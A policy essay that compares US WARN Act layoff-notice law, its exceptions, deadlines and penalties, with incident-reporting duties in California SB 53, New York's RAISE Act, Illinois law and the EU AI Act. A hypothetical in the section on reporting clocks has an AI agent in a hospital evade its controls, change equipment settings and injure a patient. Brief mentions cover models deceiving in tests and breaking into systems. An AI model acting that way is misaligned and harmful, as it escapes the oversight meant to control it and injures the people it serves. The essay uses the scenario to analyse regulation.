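Eclipse, a maker of small jets, went bankrupt in November 2008 and agreed to sell itself to its largest shareholder. The sale depended on money from a Russian state bank. For a month, Eclipse heard almost daily that the money was about to arrive, according to Justia's case summary, *In re: AE Liquidation* (2017). The money never came, and Eclipse told its furloughed workers that they had lost their jobs for good. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the closing was not probable until the day it happened.

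The Third Circuit was the sixth federal appeals court to require notice only once a layoff is probable, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Third Circuit Rules That WARN Act's "Unforeseeable Business Circumstances" Exception* (2017). The test is reasonable because if a mere possibility were enough, struggling companies would have to send notices repeatedly, and workers would learn to ignore them. But it also favours managers who keep believing good news, and Eclipse's managers had known for a month that everything depended on one bank.

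The COVID-19 pandemic tested the exceptions on a much larger scale. US Well Services, which did fracking work for oil producers, dismissed crews without advance notice on March 18, 2020. Oil prices had collapsed after a dispute between Saudi Arabia and Russia, and the pandemic was reducing demand further. The company argued that the pandemic was a natural disaster, but a federal appeals court rejected this in *Easom v. US Well Services* (Circuit Judge Stewart, 2022). The court inferred from the Act's examples of floods, earthquakes and droughts that Congress meant geological, water and weather events. Congress also knew about pandemics in 1988 and could have mentioned them.

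The court added that a disaster must be a direct cause of the layoff but need not be the only one. A factory that closes because a hurricane has cut off its power could qualify. The appeal concerned only the natural disaster exception, so the court did not decide whether the pandemic counted as an unforeseeable business circumstance for US Well.

That question came up in the case of Art Van, a furniture chain that was already going out of business when the pandemic began. On March 5, 2020, it told about 1,400 workers that their jobs would end around May 5. Its closing sales brought in more than $23 million in the first four days but only $8 million in the week ending March 15. On March 19, a buyer for 44 of its stores withdrew, and the company told workers that it would dismiss most of them the next day.

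The workers accepted that nobody could have foreseen the pandemic, but they disputed that it had caused the dismissals. A lawyer for the chain's lender had told the court that temporary furloughs might have avoided some of the costs of dismissing everyone. A bankruptcy judge nevertheless ruled for the trustee who was winding up the company. In *In re Start Man Furniture*, District Judge Williams (2022) reversed that decision because the workers had not had a fair chance to obtain the company's internal records. The trustee had produced only three largely redacted documents before asking for a ruling. Judge Williams sent the case back so the workers could seek evidence of why the company had chosen permanent dismissals.

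The requirement to explain short notice has also caused disputes. Yellow, a trucking company, laid off about 22,000 union workers on July 30, 2023, and filed for bankruptcy a week later. In December 2024, a bankruptcy judge found that Yellow's circumstances met two of the exceptions but refused to apply them because its notice "did not contain enough facts", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recounts. In June 2026, the district court found the notice sufficient and held that Yellow qualified as a faltering company, according to Thompson Coburn's *Court Affirms WARN Act Claim Disallowance Against Yellow Corporation*. The Teamsters union has appealed, according to Weil's *Delaware Court Offers New Guidance on WARN Act Defenses for Distressed Employers*. Because two courts can disagree about whether the same notice gave enough facts, a law that requires a "brief statement"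 should list the facts to include.

### Paying workers instead of warning them

With pay in lieu of notice, the employer dismisses people at once and pays them for the time they would have worked after receiving notice. The Labor Department says that neither the Act nor the regulations recognise this practice. But the Act subtracts wages paid during the missing notice period from the back pay an employer would owe, so an employer that has already paid 60 days' wages would owe little more if it lost in court.

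Other employers ask workers to waive their right to notice, sometimes in exchange for severance pay. Courts have enforced such waivers. A federal appeals court held in 2000, in a case involving a Mexican airline, that a worker's release could cover WARN claims without mentioning the Act. Workers can still challenge a waiver they did not sign voluntarily, and in 2002 a New York court let a case continue for that reason.

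A worker may be happy with either arrangement, since two paid months to look for a job can be better than two more months at a failing company. But GAO found that without advance notice, the state is less likely to be able to help workers at the workplace before they leave. When workers sign away their claims, the employer must still notify the state, but the people most likely to sue no longer can, and the state unit that needed the information has no right to sue under the Act.

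GAO did not measure how many employers use these methods. A Labor Department official told GAO of 553 inquiries about the Act in 2002. Workers made the most inquiries, and their most common questions were about severance and what employers did in place of notice. These inquiries suggest that the practices were familiar, but people mostly call when something has gone wrong.

An employer representative told GAO that some employers use pay in lieu of notice or waivers because they are unsure how the law applies to them. The payment then protects them if they have misread the thresholds.

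Employers also fear that workers will leave early or commit sabotage. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice, and only a few reported hardship or sabotage, but the interviews probably understate the risk. GAO had picked 50 employers at random, but 18 had closed entirely or could not be found, and nine declined to take part. The interviews therefore left out many of the companies in the worst trouble, for which losing staff early might have mattered most.

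### What Swedish workers gained from notice and from money

Economists have measured the effects of both notice and payment in Sweden, where employers and workers may agree to replace notice with severance. Swedish law requires one to six months' notice, depending on length of service. Many agreements for private-sector white-collar workers add six months for people over 55 with at least ten years' service. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compares white-collar workers who were just over 55 when they received notice with those just under. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference at 55 should come from the extra notice rights.

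Workers just over 55 received about 2.6 months more notice than those just under, who received 6.7 months. They also received about half a month's wage more in severance, which suggests that some employers bought back part of the extra notice. Tax records do not list severance separately, so the economists estimated it by subtracting expected wages from what the employer paid that year. Their estimates closely matched the severance that firms reported in a survey.

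The older group spent less time without work, and their next jobs paid about 3 percent more. To find out whether time or money caused this, the economists also studied younger workers who lost their jobs alongside many people over 55. These younger workers tended to get larger severance payments, probably because unions negotiated for everyone in the layoff.

| | Time without a job over two years | Wage in the next job |
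|---|---|---|
| One more month of notice | 0.6 months less | 1.7% higher |
| About one more month's pay in severance | 1.5 months more | No clear effect |

These estimates depend on the assumption that having older colleagues in a layoff affects younger workers only through the package they receive. If that is true, money is a poor substitute for notice for getting people into new jobs. The people who accept money may still prefer it, particularly if they would gain little from starting their job search early.

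Cederlöf and colleagues argue that paying workers to give up notice can be efficient. Suppose notice would cost an employer 40,000 kronor in lost output but is worth 25,000 to the worker. If the employer offers 30,000 kronor to skip the notice, both are better off. If notice is instead worth 60,000 to the worker, the employer will not offer enough, and the worker gets the notice. The right to notice makes the employer take the worker's interests into account, and the option to pay avoids notice that would cost the employer more than it is worth to the worker.

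Those costs seem substantial. The economists estimate that a worker's productivity falls by about a third after notice. GAO asked about resignations and sabotage, which would not have revealed whether people worked more slowly, though the Swedish estimate may not apply to America's much shorter 60-day notice. The economists put the net gain from the extra notice rights at 0.29 of a month's wage per worker. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 1.0, so the longer notice may not have produced a net gain.

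When an employer and a worker trade notice for money, they also have no reason to consider how the deal affects others. The same study estimates that the extra notice rights were worth about 0.41 of a month's wage per worker to the Swedish government, through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, though this figure is imprecise too.

Sweden limits this problem by requiring employers to send the state the same reports even when they pay severance. An employer that plans to lay off at least five workers at one plant within three months must report the plan to the Public Employment Service. It must then submit a list of the workers and their dismissal dates at least two months before the first dismissal. The economists could study workers who took money instead of notice because those workers were still in the government's register.

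### Exits in AI reporting laws

The WARN exceptions shorten the notice period but still require employers to give notice and explain why it was shortened. The main exemptions in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act work differently.

| Exit | What happens to the duty | Does the AI authority learn of the event? |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not materially contribute to the harm (SB 53) | Removed | No |
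| The model's information was already public (SB 53) | Removed | No |
| The deception occurred in a test designed to elicit it (SB 53) | Removed | No |
| The developer redacts trade secrets or security details (SB 53) | Narrowed, for published documents only | Incident reports are unaffected |
| The developer follows a designated federal reporting rule (SB 53) | Moved to the federal rule | Not necessarily |
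| Another EU law has equivalent reporting duties (EU AI Act) | Narrowed to breaches of fundamental rights | Only of those breaches |

The first two exemptions come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose someone uses a frontier model to help make a weapon that kills 60 people. The developer might conclude that a textbook contained substantially the same instructions, so the risk from that information does not count as catastrophic. The developer might be right, but the state would never see its reasoning, because a developer that considers itself exempt files nothing. By contrast, an employer that relies on a WARN exception has to put its reason in writing and prove it if workers sue.

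SB 53 handles redactions much better. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the safety documents they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. Readers can see that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for it later.

AI laws could treat exemptions that remove the reporting duty in the same way. A developer that relied on one would file a short statement of what happened, which exemption it was using and the facts that supported it. To keep the number of statements manageable, the law could require them only when someone had died or suffered serious injury, or when a model had affected systems outside the developer's control. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in writing after the Hugging Face hack why it thought no full report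 was due.

The developer should also have to prove that the exemption applies, since it holds the logs, just as Art Van's trustee held the company's records. A judge could send the Art Van case back and let the workers seek documents. An AI regulator needs legal power to demand the underlying records, or it will have to accept the developer's summary.

The rule that protected Eclipse fits AI reporting less well. Courts let employers wait until a closing is probable partly because an early warning can do damage, such as frightening off customers. A confidential report to a regulator does not carry the same risk, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A leak could still hurt the developer, but the regulator should deal with that by protecting the reports better. The possibility of a leak does not justify letting a developer delay its report for a month because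 its engineers keep saying that everything is probably fine.

### When an exemption is justified

A detailed account of how thieves copied a model's weights could help other thieves, particularly before the developer has fixed the weakness. Sending the details to several agencies would also give attackers more places to steal them from. These risks justify keeping technical details out of public documents, and perhaps out of the first report to a regulator, but they don't justify hiding the theft itself. The developer could send a short first report and then provide the sensitive details through a secure channel, which would deal with most of the risk.

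Duplicate reports are also a burden. If an AI component in a medical device injures a patient, the engineers who understand the fault should be fixing it, not describing it to two authorities on different forms. Under the EU AI Act, the manufacturer reports the injury under the medical device rules, to officials who know about medical devices. But an AI regulator may miss a pattern that links the device to software in other industries. Requiring the first authority to forward a copy to the AI regulator would solve this without giving the manufacturer more work.

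SB 53 is riskier on this point. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule counts as complying with California's. The federal rule need not require anyone to send the reports to California, so the state could know which developers had chosen the federal rule but nothing about their incidents. Cal OES could avoid this by designating a rule only after the federal agency agrees to share reports.

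The exemption for tests also has a sound purpose. Researchers provoke models into deceiving them to learn when the models will do it. If developers had to report every such deception, Cal OES would receive many reports of tests that had worked as planned, and developers might run fewer tests. This reasoning does not apply once a model affects someone outside the test. If a model breaks into a company's systems, the company suffers the same damage whether the developer was running an evaluation or a commercial service.

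### Settlements that keep harm secret

The closest AI counterpart to a WARN waiver is a private settlement with a confidentiality clause. Suppose a patient falls ill after a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. The developer offers $200,000 if the patient drops the claim and tells nobody. The patient may reasonably accept, since a lawsuit could take years and still fail. The developer avoids bad publicity, but other patients may keep receiving the same advice.

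The Swedish argument for letting people trade their rights for money is weaker for AI incident reporting. A Swedish worker who accepts severance mainly gives up a personal benefit, although the government may lose some revenue. But a patient who is paid to stay silent about an AI incident also withholds a warning that could protect other people, and the developer has no reason to pay for what the warning is worth to those people.

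A settlement cannot cancel a developer's duty to report to the state. But a single illness falls far below SB 53's threshold, so the developer usually has no duty to report one. The injured person may then be the only one outside the company who knows enough to alert anyone. California accepts reports from the public, but someone who has signed a broad confidentiality clause may be afraid to send one, even if a court would not enforce the clause.

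SB 53 protects some insiders from this kind of pressure. It prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. It does not cover customers or injured members of the public. A legislature could protect them too by voiding any settlement term that prevents someone from reporting harm to a regulator. The parties could still keep the settlement amount secret, so the developer would lose little of what it can legitimately expect from a settlement.

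## Deadlines and when the clock starts

In February 2009, New York began to require 90 days' notice of mass layoffs instead of the 60 days in the federal WARN Act. According to economists at the Cleveland Fed, the median notice period in employers' filings there rose from close to 60 days to close to 90 as soon as the law took effect, and it has stayed at that level since. Illinois has its own WARN law but kept the 60-day period, and its median did not rise. Both states were in the same national recession, so that is unlikely to explain the change in New York.

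This is the clearest evidence on deadlines from layoff law, and it suggests that employers that file notices give the number of days the statute requires. It does not cover employers that never file. Suppose 100 employers owe notice and 36 give it, the compliance rate GAO found nationally. If all 36 switch from 60 days' notice to 90, the median notice rises to 90 days, but workers at the other 64 employers still get no warning. The median would also rise if employers that could not manage 90 days stopped filing.

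New Jersey made the same change in 2023, but the Cleveland Fed economists found its data too noisy to interpret. *WARNing* (2025), an analysis by the layoff-data company Revelio Labs, reports a median notice of 92 days in New Jersey, the longest of any state. That fits the New York result, but the analysis gives no figure from before the change.

### How late WARN notices are

In GAO's sample for 2001, 68 percent of notices gave the full 60 days, but the average notice period was only 49 days. The other notices must therefore have averaged no more than about 26 days.

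Revelio Labs found that notice periods in 2023 and 2024 clustered at exactly 60 days and at zero days, meaning notice on the day of the layoff. More than 60 percent of the notices in 2024 gave at least 60 days, compared with 13 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed many businesses suddenly. Revelio Labs attributes the same-day notices mainly to lawful exceptions, but the dates alone cannot confirm that.

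WARN Feed's *How much notice did workers actually get?* (2026), published by a service that sells layoff alerts, gives different figures for the same years. It found that 53 percent of notices in 2024 and 28 percent in 2020 gave at least 60 days. In 2025 the share was 59 percent. Only about half of its 61,431 records have usable dates. In another 12,212, the layoff comes before the notice, which could mean a very late notice or a clerical error. If all of those were late, the share of short notices since 1988 would be 63 percent instead of 49.

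Several states also publish the date they received a notice, which may be days or weeks after workers received it. A notice recorded as giving 57 days may therefore have been on time. The exact share of short notices is uncertain, and a short interval doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. But in both sources, a large minority of notices give less than 60 days.

Layoff notices spike at 60 days because employers that can plan ahead often give only the legal minimum. If AI developers behave the same way, many reports under a 15-day limit will arrive around day 15, even when the developer could have sent them on day 3.

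### Why a deadline after an incident works differently

Employers count layoff notice back from a date they choose, so an employer in New York could give 90 days instead of 60 by announcing its decision earlier or dismissing people later. The longer period also gave workers more time to look for jobs.

The deadline for reporting an AI incident runs forward from a discovery by the developer. The developer can't postpone the incident, and a shorter deadline doesn't make the evidence appear sooner. A longer deadline mainly helps the developer, and the public is usually better off with a shorter one unless it is so short that the reports contain nothing useful.

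The New York result therefore applies to only part of the delay. A developer needs time to realise what has happened, and then time to file. Cutting the limit from 15 days to 72 hours should make developers file faster once they know, since companies that file tend to keep to the limit the law sets. It won't make them recognise an incident sooner, and they may take longer if they can influence when the clock starts.

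Many of the same-day WARN notices probably come from layoffs the employer did not foresee, for which the Act sets no fixed notice period. Nobody can tell from the dates how many of those employers could have warned workers a week earlier. A regulator would have the same difficulty with an AI law that required only "prompt" reports.

### The clocks in AI reporting laws

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police instead of Cal OES.

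SB 53's 24-hour rule covers less than it seems to because, except under the deception clause, a critical safety incident must already have harmed somebody. A developer that sees its model about to injure someone for the first time will therefore usually have no duty under the law to warn anyone within 24 hours.

New York has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows only 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The statute does not specify that the earlier of these counts, but the second would serve no purpose if a developer could wait for its own determination.

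The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter limit and the reasonable-belief standard as improvements on California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists both among the main differences. New York also avoids the gap in California's federal-rule exemption by requiring a developer that follows a federal rule instead to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

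Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 when death or serious injury is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The clock there also starts with a reasonable belief, according to Morrison Foerster. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary appears to date large developers' duties, including incident reporting, from January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that nearly every major frontier developer has users in these states and is therefore subject to such laws. Once New York's law takes effect, most of them will have to report incidents there within 72 hours, regardless of California's deadline. New York may forward the reports to other governments but does not have to, so California could still learn of an incident well after New York does.

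Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets two deadlines. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also report within a fixed number of days after it becomes aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating. Sidhu and colleagues list these periods as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, makes some providers report to the AI Office instead of national authorities but leaves these periods unchanged, according to Schwab and colleagues.

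| Law | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Shorter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
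| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Immediately, and within 15 days | A likely causal link; the 15 days run from awareness | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not stated | None |

None of these clocks starts when the incident occurs, because a developer can't report something it doesn't know about.

Many other rules have no fixed deadline. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only six set a definite period. Three of the six are EU provisions. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, and a Brazilian rule on AI in the courts allows 72 hours. Most of the other 21 use words such as "promptly" or "in a reasonable timeframe", or leave the period to an authority that has not yet set it.

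Without a stated period, a regulator would have to persuade a court, case by case, that a report was not "prompt". Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that there is no point at which a company breaches such a duty, since a court could surely decide that six months is too long. With a 15-day limit, anyone can see that a report on day 16 is late, provided they know when day 0 was.

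### One incident under each clock

Suppose a developer's AI agent adjusts equipment in a hospital. On day 0, it gets around its controls and changes a setting, and a patient suffers a serious injury. The developer's monitoring software records an unusual command, but nobody at the company knows about the injury. On day 3, the hospital complains. An engineer compares the times and writes to a colleague that the model probably caused the injury. On day 20, the company's investigation confirms it.

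Suppose also that all these laws cover the event and that the agent's work at the hospital ended on day 0, so nobody is in further danger and the 24-hour limits don't apply.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| EU Article 73 | Day 3 | Immediately, and by day 18 at the latest |
| California, if a well-founded suspicion counts as discovery | Day 3 | Day 18 |
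| California, if only confirmation counts as discovery | Day 20 | Day 35 |
| Imaginary rule: 72 hours from confirmation | Day 20 | Day 23 |

The starting point can matter more than the number of days. The hypothetical 72-hour rule produces a later report than California's 15-day rule if the California clock starts when the developer suspects an incident. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so both California dates are arguable until the state or a court settles what the word means.

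Starting the clock at confirmation also gives companies a reason to investigate slowly. If the company took until day 60 to confirm the cause, its California report would be due on day 75 under the second reading, while its New York report would still be due on day 6. The company could gain the extra time without lying, by assigning one engineer to the case instead of ten or by waiting for an outside law firm to review the findings before anyone wrote down a conclusion.

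New York's clock depends on the facts the developer has learned, whatever it thinks of them. The engineer's message on day 3 would be strong evidence that the company had enough facts. The company could reply that two events happening at the same time prove little. The company might also discourage staff from putting suspicions in writing, which would make both its investigations and its reports worse. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing examples of facts that are enough for a reasonable belief, such as a complaint of injury that matches an entry in the developer's logs.

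The EU's outer limit is a useful addition, but it has a weakness. An event is a "serious incident" only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to it, so a provider could claim that it was not "aware" of a serious incident until it confirmed its system's role on day 20. The provider would still have a separate duty to report once a causal link was reasonably likely, so the EU rule depends less on the meaning of "aware" than California's does on the meaning of "discovering".

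Checking whether a report was on time requires two dates. WARN notices contain the date of the layoff, and states record when the notice was sent or arrived, so Revelio Labs and WARN Feed could calculate thousands of notice periods without asking employers. California and New York require an AI incident report to give the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it or first had reason to believe it had happened. If the hospital report reached Cal OES on day 30, the agency could not tell from the required contents whether it was late.

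The European Commission's draft template asks for the dates when an incident began, ended and was detected, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but doesn't formally define these terms. They also describe a proposal to have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Cal OES could ask for the same information on its own form, since SB 53 sets out only what a report must include. The most useful dates would be when the first automated alert occurred, when the first complaint arrived, and when an employee first suspected the model.

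### Reporting in stages

A short deadline can make reports less accurate. On day 6, the developer in the example knows that its model probably injured a patient but not how the model got around its controls. If the report has to explain the cause, the developer must guess, and a wrong guess might lead the regulator to warn other hospitals about the wrong fault.

Staged reporting avoids most of this problem by requiring less at first. The developer sends a short notice of what it has seen, which model was involved and whether the danger continues, then updates as it learns more, and a final report once it has established the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template works roughly this way. Early reports cover what went wrong and the likely cause, and only the final report has to give definitive root causes.

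The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models sets the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Developers that sign it send an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. They then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Other proposed forms ask for much more at the start. Sidhu and colleagues found that those from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, use detailed categories of cause. These categories make incidents easier to compare, but a developer that fills them in on day 6 may be recording guesses as data. Open questions have the opposite weakness, because a company can answer them vaguely. It makes sense to put open questions in the first notice and detailed categories in the final report, when the developer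 should know the answers.

Faster reporting also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer has ten suspicions like the one in the example each year, and four turn out to be correct. If the clock starts at reasonable belief, the developer sends ten first notices and later withdraws six. If it starts at confirmation, the developer sends only the four correct reports, but the regulator receives them on day 35 under the later California reading, instead of day 6 under New York's rule. Hearing of four real injuries 29 days earlier seems worth the small effort of reading six short notices that are later withdrawn, especially if the same model is still running in other hospitals.

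Developers may worry that an early report will count against them if it proves wrong. SB 53 addresses part of this worry. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An AI law could explicitly give first notices the same protection, as long as the developer corrects any errors once it learns of them.

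California and New York allow developers to correct a report but do not require it. In the example, the developer could report on day 6 that its model might have played a part in an equipment fault, confirm on day 20 that the model had evaded its controls, and never tell the state about the evasion. This gap matters more in New York, where the first report comes sooner and will usually contain less.

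Both states should make follow-up reports compulsory. A developer could have 72 hours from reasonable belief to send a first report of a few lines, then send an update every four weeks until it files a final report that gives the cause. The follow-up deadlines would be much easier to enforce than the first, because a regulator that has the first report knows when the next one is due.

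## Penalties and who can enforce them

An employer that gives late notice or no notice under the WARN Act has to pay only if someone sues. It then owes mainly back pay, roughly the wages it would have paid if it had given notice. In California, a large AI developer that hides a critical safety incident risks a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can ask a court to impose it. Whether either penalty is enough to make a company report depends on how likely the company is to get caught and how much reporting would hurt it.

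### What an employer owes for missing notice

Section 5 of the U.S. Act requires the employer to pay each worker a day's pay for each day of missing notice, at the worker's final rate or average rate over the last three years, whichever is higher. The employer also owes lost benefits, including medical bills that its health plan would have covered. Liability is capped at 60 days or half the number of days the worker was employed, whichever is less.

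An employer that has missed the deadline still has a reason to give notice quickly, because it owes more for each day it waits. If it gives 45 days' notice, for example, it owes 15 days' pay.

The employer can subtract wages it paid for the missing period, health premiums it kept paying, and any payment it had no legal duty to make. A court can also reduce the total if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was obeying the law. According to GAO, the court halved the employer's liability for good faith even in the 1998 Mississippi case, in which the employer gave neither notice nor an explanation.

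An employer that fails to notify the local government can owe that government up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over the full 60-day notice period, however many people lose their jobs. But it owes the government nothing if it pays the workers what they are due within three weeks of ordering the layoff. The Act sets no penalty at all for failing to notify the state unit that helps laid-off workers.

The WARN Act compensates workers who don't get notice but barely penalizes employers for failing to notify the authorities. Drafters of an AI law should not copy this approach, because AI incident reports go to the authorities and the people harmed may never see them.

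### Sixty days' pay or forty-two

The Act does not specify whether the 60 days of back pay are calendar days or working days. Suppose an employer dismisses 200 people who each earn $200 a day and gives no notice. It owes $2.4 million if a court counts all 60 calendar days, but $1.68 million if the court counts the about 42 working days in that period.

GAO found in 2003 that the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the only federal appeals court to count calendar days when calculating back pay. The other appeals courts that had ruled on the question counted working days, reasoning that back pay should match what people would have earned in the period. The same violation therefore cost 43 percent more in Philadelphia than in a state where courts counted working days. Lawyers for both employers and workers told GAO they wanted Congress to decide the question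 either way, because a known figure would make cases easier to settle.

Counting working days makes the penalty weak, even though it looks fairer. An employer that gives notice pays $1.68 million in wages over the 60 days and gets 60 days of work in return. An employer that gives no notice gets no work, but it pays the same amount if it loses in court and nothing if nobody sues. Apart from benefits and legal fees, the most it can lose by not giving notice is the value of that work.

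If a plant has run out of orders, work done during the notice period may be worth nothing. The employer is then no worse off staying silent, even if it is certain to lose in court. Under the calendar-day reading, silence costs the employer more than notice only if its chance of having to pay is above 70 percent.

Back pay is a stronger deterrent when workers still have work to do during the notice period. The Swedish economists who studied notice and severance estimated that productivity falls by about a third once workers receive notice. If that also held for 60 days' notice in America, and the workers were otherwise worth their wages, giving notice would cost the employer in the example about $560,000. Skipping notice would then be cheaper only if the chance of having to pay back pay were below 33 percent when it is counted in working days, or 23 percent when it is counted in calendar days.

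### Enforcement through lawsuits

A single worker in the example could recover between $8,400 and $12,000, which is too little for most lawyers to take on a federal case. The Act makes such cases more practical by letting people sue on behalf of others in the same position. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1996 that unions can sue for their members. A court can also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, whether the winner is a worker or an employer.

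That is a real risk for workers because they usually have to sue before they can see the payroll. In a 2001 case on GAO's list, a court in Puerto Rico found that the employer had laid off only 14 people. In Maine, the employer had fewer than 100 workers, which weakened the claim. A Michigan court decided that fewer than 50 people had lost their jobs, then reversed itself because it was unclear whether some of them could have expected the company to call them back. Thresholds were the most common dispute in the 68 reported decisions that GAO reviewed.

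Workers can't be sure how long they have to sue, because the Act sets no time limit for lawsuits. In 1995 the Supreme Court told judges to borrow the limit from the most similar state law, so lawyers have to argue about which law that is, and the answer varies from state to state. GAO suggested that Congress set one national limit and clarify how to calculate damages, but Congress has done neither.

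Workers who win may still have trouble collecting, since a company that has just closed may have no money left. In one Pennsylvania case, workers tried to hold their employer's lender responsible for the missing notice, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2001.

The 68 decisions date from 1998 to 2002, about 14 a year. In 2001, employers appear to have given no notice of 1,257 closings and layoffs that required it. If each decision concerned a different event, only about one event in 90 would have led to a reported decision. The share of employers that faced a claim was certainly higher, because many lawsuits settle or end without a reported decision. But nobody seems to have measured that share, so even after three decades we do not know how likely an employer is to pay for failing to give notice.

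The best evidence that lawsuits matter is their timing. The Cleveland Fed economists found that lawsuits over the Act became more common from 1991, just before the share of workers with long written notice rose. But this is only a correlation between two national trends.

The disagreement between the courts would allow a better test. If larger penalties produce more notice, notice should have increased more in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware than in neighbouring states after the Third Circuit chose calendar days. No published study seems to have checked this.

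### Stronger penalties for missing notice

New Jersey used to require employers to pay severance only if they gave too little notice of a mass layoff. Each worker was owed a week's pay for every full year of service. Since April 2023, employers have owed this severance in every mass layoff, even with full notice, and those that give too little notice owe each worker another four weeks' pay.

This is much better for workers, but it may have weakened employers' incentive to give notice. Suppose each of the 200 workers has been with the company for ten years. Under the old rule, giving notice saved the employer ten weeks' pay per worker. Under the new one, it saves only four, because the employer owes ten weeks' pay whether or not it gives notice.

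If an employer in Great Britain fails to consult about mass redundancies, an employment tribunal can order it to pay each worker a "protective award". The tribunal decides how many days' pay to award based on how serious the failure was, so workers don't have to prove that they lost anything. The maximum was 90 days' pay until April 2026, when the Employment Rights Act 2025 raised it to 180. Failing to notify the government is a separate criminal offence, so the law also protects the authorities' need for information.

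The P&O Ferries case showed why the old maximum could be too low. In March 2022 the company dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without consulting their unions and offered them compensation. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that the company had been required to consult and had chosen not to. An employer that thinks this way treats the award as one of the costs of the layoff.

A 2009 U.S. House bill, which did not become law, would have replaced back pay with two days' pay for every calendar day of missing notice. This would have ended the argument over which days to count and made skipping notice cost employers much more than the wages it saved them.

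The table applies each rule to the same 200 workers, who each earn $1,000 a week and have ten years' service. It shows how much more the employer owes if it gives no notice or, in Britain, fails to consult.

| Rule | Extra amount owed |
|---|---|
| New Jersey since April 2023 (state law only) | $0.8 million |
| WARN Act, working days | $1.68 million |
| New Jersey before April 2023 (state law only) | $2.0 million |
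| WARN Act, calendar days | $2.4 million |
| Great Britain before April 2026, maximum | $2.6 million |
| 2009 House bill, for 60 missing days | $4.8 million |
| Great Britain since April 2026, maximum | $5.1 million |

There is no good evidence yet on whether the larger sums change what employers do. The British increase is only months old, and nobody appears to have studied how New Jersey's severance change affected notice. The older state laws don't provide good evidence either, because notice rose most in the states that gave workers no right to sue, and that was probably for other reasons.

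### Penalties in AI reporting laws

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the text in AGORA. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty applies only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

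New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's text sets the same limits. Both states fine only large developers, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

Legislators in California and New York started with much higher penalties. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that include a cut in the maximum penalty, which was originally $10 million. New York's law first allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

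The European Union can impose far larger fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to its questions. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

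Member states handle fines for high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the Act's text, shows that national courts or other bodies may impose these fines and each state must tell the Commission every year which ones it has issued. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected violation.

| Law | Maximum penalty for failing to report | Who can enforce it | Can the people affected sue over the silence? |
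|---|---|---|---|
| WARN Act | 60 days' pay and benefits per worker, plus $30,000 | Workers, unions, local governments | Yes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission | No |

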